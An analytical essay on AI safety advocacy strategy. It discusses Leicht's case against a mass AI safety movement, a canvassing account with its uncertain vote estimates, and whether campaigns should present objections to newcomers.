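In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht (2025) argues that a popular campaign for AI safety would probably do more harm than good. A movement needs a simple demand that stays the same for years, such as leaving the European Union. Useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology, and a movement built around pausing at the level of GPT-4, a model from 2023, would have been stuck with an unworkable demand within two years. Road safety campaigners can move from seatbelts to speed limits because everyone can count deaths, but an AI safety movement would find it hard to explain a change of course because nobody can see the risk of extinction fall.

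Such a movement would also have to recruit people angry about jobs, inequality or technology companies, and Leicht expects those issues to dominate it. Politicians might then satisfy it with rules that do nothing about catastrophic risk.

Leicht argues that organised support can destroy the value of genuine support. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws. Leicht thinks they did so because public opposition to the ban looked genuine. If safety organisations had visibly paid for that opposition, supporters of the ban could have called it fake. He also fears that the public would blame expert organisations for protesters' excesses.

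Leicht values expert advocacy and private meetings with politicians, but he also wants narrow groups that speak for a real constituency, such as young people, artists or workers. Trippenbach and colleagues agree with him that a movement focused narrowly on AI safety is a bad idea. Unlike him, they want to build broader public pressure, because they think technology lobbyists will win any contest that the public ignores.

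*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* proposes going to unions, churches and town halls to look for common ground, for example on the concentration of power. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that little now connects striking Hollywood writers, neighbours protesting against a data centre and researchers who write about the singularity. A coalition of people who want different things may also be most vulnerable to the drift that Leicht describes.

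Leicht's strategy depends on how officials interpret public support, and he offers political judgement instead of measurements. Researchers could show legislative staff the same letters from voters and tell a random half that an advocacy group had organised them. If that half took the letters much less seriously, the result would strongly support Leicht's argument. Emails from constituents changed legislators' votes in the New Hampshire experiment, so public pressure can work, but that doesn't show how officials would react to pressure they thought was manufactured.

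### What canvassing can and can't show

*Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a campaign volunteer, describes about five shifts of canvassing in New York for Alex Bores, a Democratic candidate for Congress who favours AI safety rules. The volunteer had canvassed for around 160 hours since 2020 and had never seen an issue interest voters this much. About 90% of voters had the full conversation about AI. The volunteer judged four to eight conversations an hour to be persuasive, meaning that the voter took a leaflet or gave contact details and the volunteer guessed that the conversation had made the voter at least 15% more likely to choose Bores.

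If we take the guess as 15 percentage points, the volunteer gained 0.6 to 1.2 extra votes per hour, which would be an extraordinarily effective use of a volunteer's time. If the true effect was 1.5 points, each extra vote would take about 8 to 17 hours. We can't tell from the account which is closer to the truth, because the volunteer had no comparison group and didn't check how anybody voted. The volunteer was also talking to people who had stopped to read a campaign flyer.

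A reader objected that these voters weren't discussing existential risk. To most people, the reader argued, losing control of AI means that companies, governments and employers control it and ordinary people don't, so the volunteer and the voter could agree that "we could lose control over it" and mean entirely different things. The volunteer replied that shared alarm was the right place for a conversation with a voter to end up, and that political allies don't need the same P(doom).

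Both points are valid, and which matters more depends on the goal. A voter who supports Bores because they distrust employers still gives him a vote. But the conversation is not evidence that the voter has accepted the case for existential risk, or would support a halt to AI development that eliminated jobs.

Canvassing is a good way to find out whether people will talk, which phrases they understand and what they ask. A canvasser could ask people what "losing control" means to them before explaining it. To learn whether the conversations win votes, a campaign would have to choose at random which homes to visit, then survey people in both the visited and unvisited homes.

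### One-sided arguments for people who know little

If newcomers change their minds the most, a campaign guided by the evidence will target the people least able to notice what its arguments leave out. They may not notice falsehoods either. In experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, so a shift in opinion doesn't show that the audience has checked the argument.

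Campaigns have good reasons to leave out counterarguments. A short video has room for one idea. People know that a campaign argues for one side, and nobody expects an advertisement against smoking to include the tobacco industry's reply. AI companies can afford to present the other side themselves. Someone who sincerely believes that everyone may die has a reason to say so as effectively as they honestly can, and people who haven't heard the argument can't weigh it. Showing objections can also reduce concern, since P(doom) mostly fell in the AI Impacts poll that included them.

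But unlike the danger of smoking, the probability of extinction from AI is in serious dispute. The forecasters described earlier remained far apart after eight weeks of debate. A campaign that hides this disagreement from newcomers withholds the information they most need to decide how much to trust the campaign.

MIRI's reasoning supports giving newcomers some protection. It wants discussions with technical audiences partly to put itself "on trial", because it thinks only they can hold it to a high standard. If so, someone else has to raise objections on newcomers' behalf. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* argues that telling people "we can all agree" pressures them, whereas plainly stating a belief leaves them free to reject it.

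Campaigners also have a selfish reason to include objections. In the updating model described earlier, newcomers who change their minds are easily persuaded back, and they may feel deceived if they hear the best objection from an opponent. A campaign could present the strongest objection with a reply, as at Harvard, where P(doom) rose despite the objections. In a short video, it could say that experts disagree and link to both sides.

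A campaigner who starts with everyday harms can talk truthfully about how chatbots harm children while caring mainly about extinction. That seems acceptable if the harm is real and the proposed rules would reduce it, but much less so if the campaigner hides the larger aim from people who sign the petition. As a check, the campaigner could wait a few weeks, explain that aim and the best objections to it to a sample of signers, and ask whether they would still have signed.
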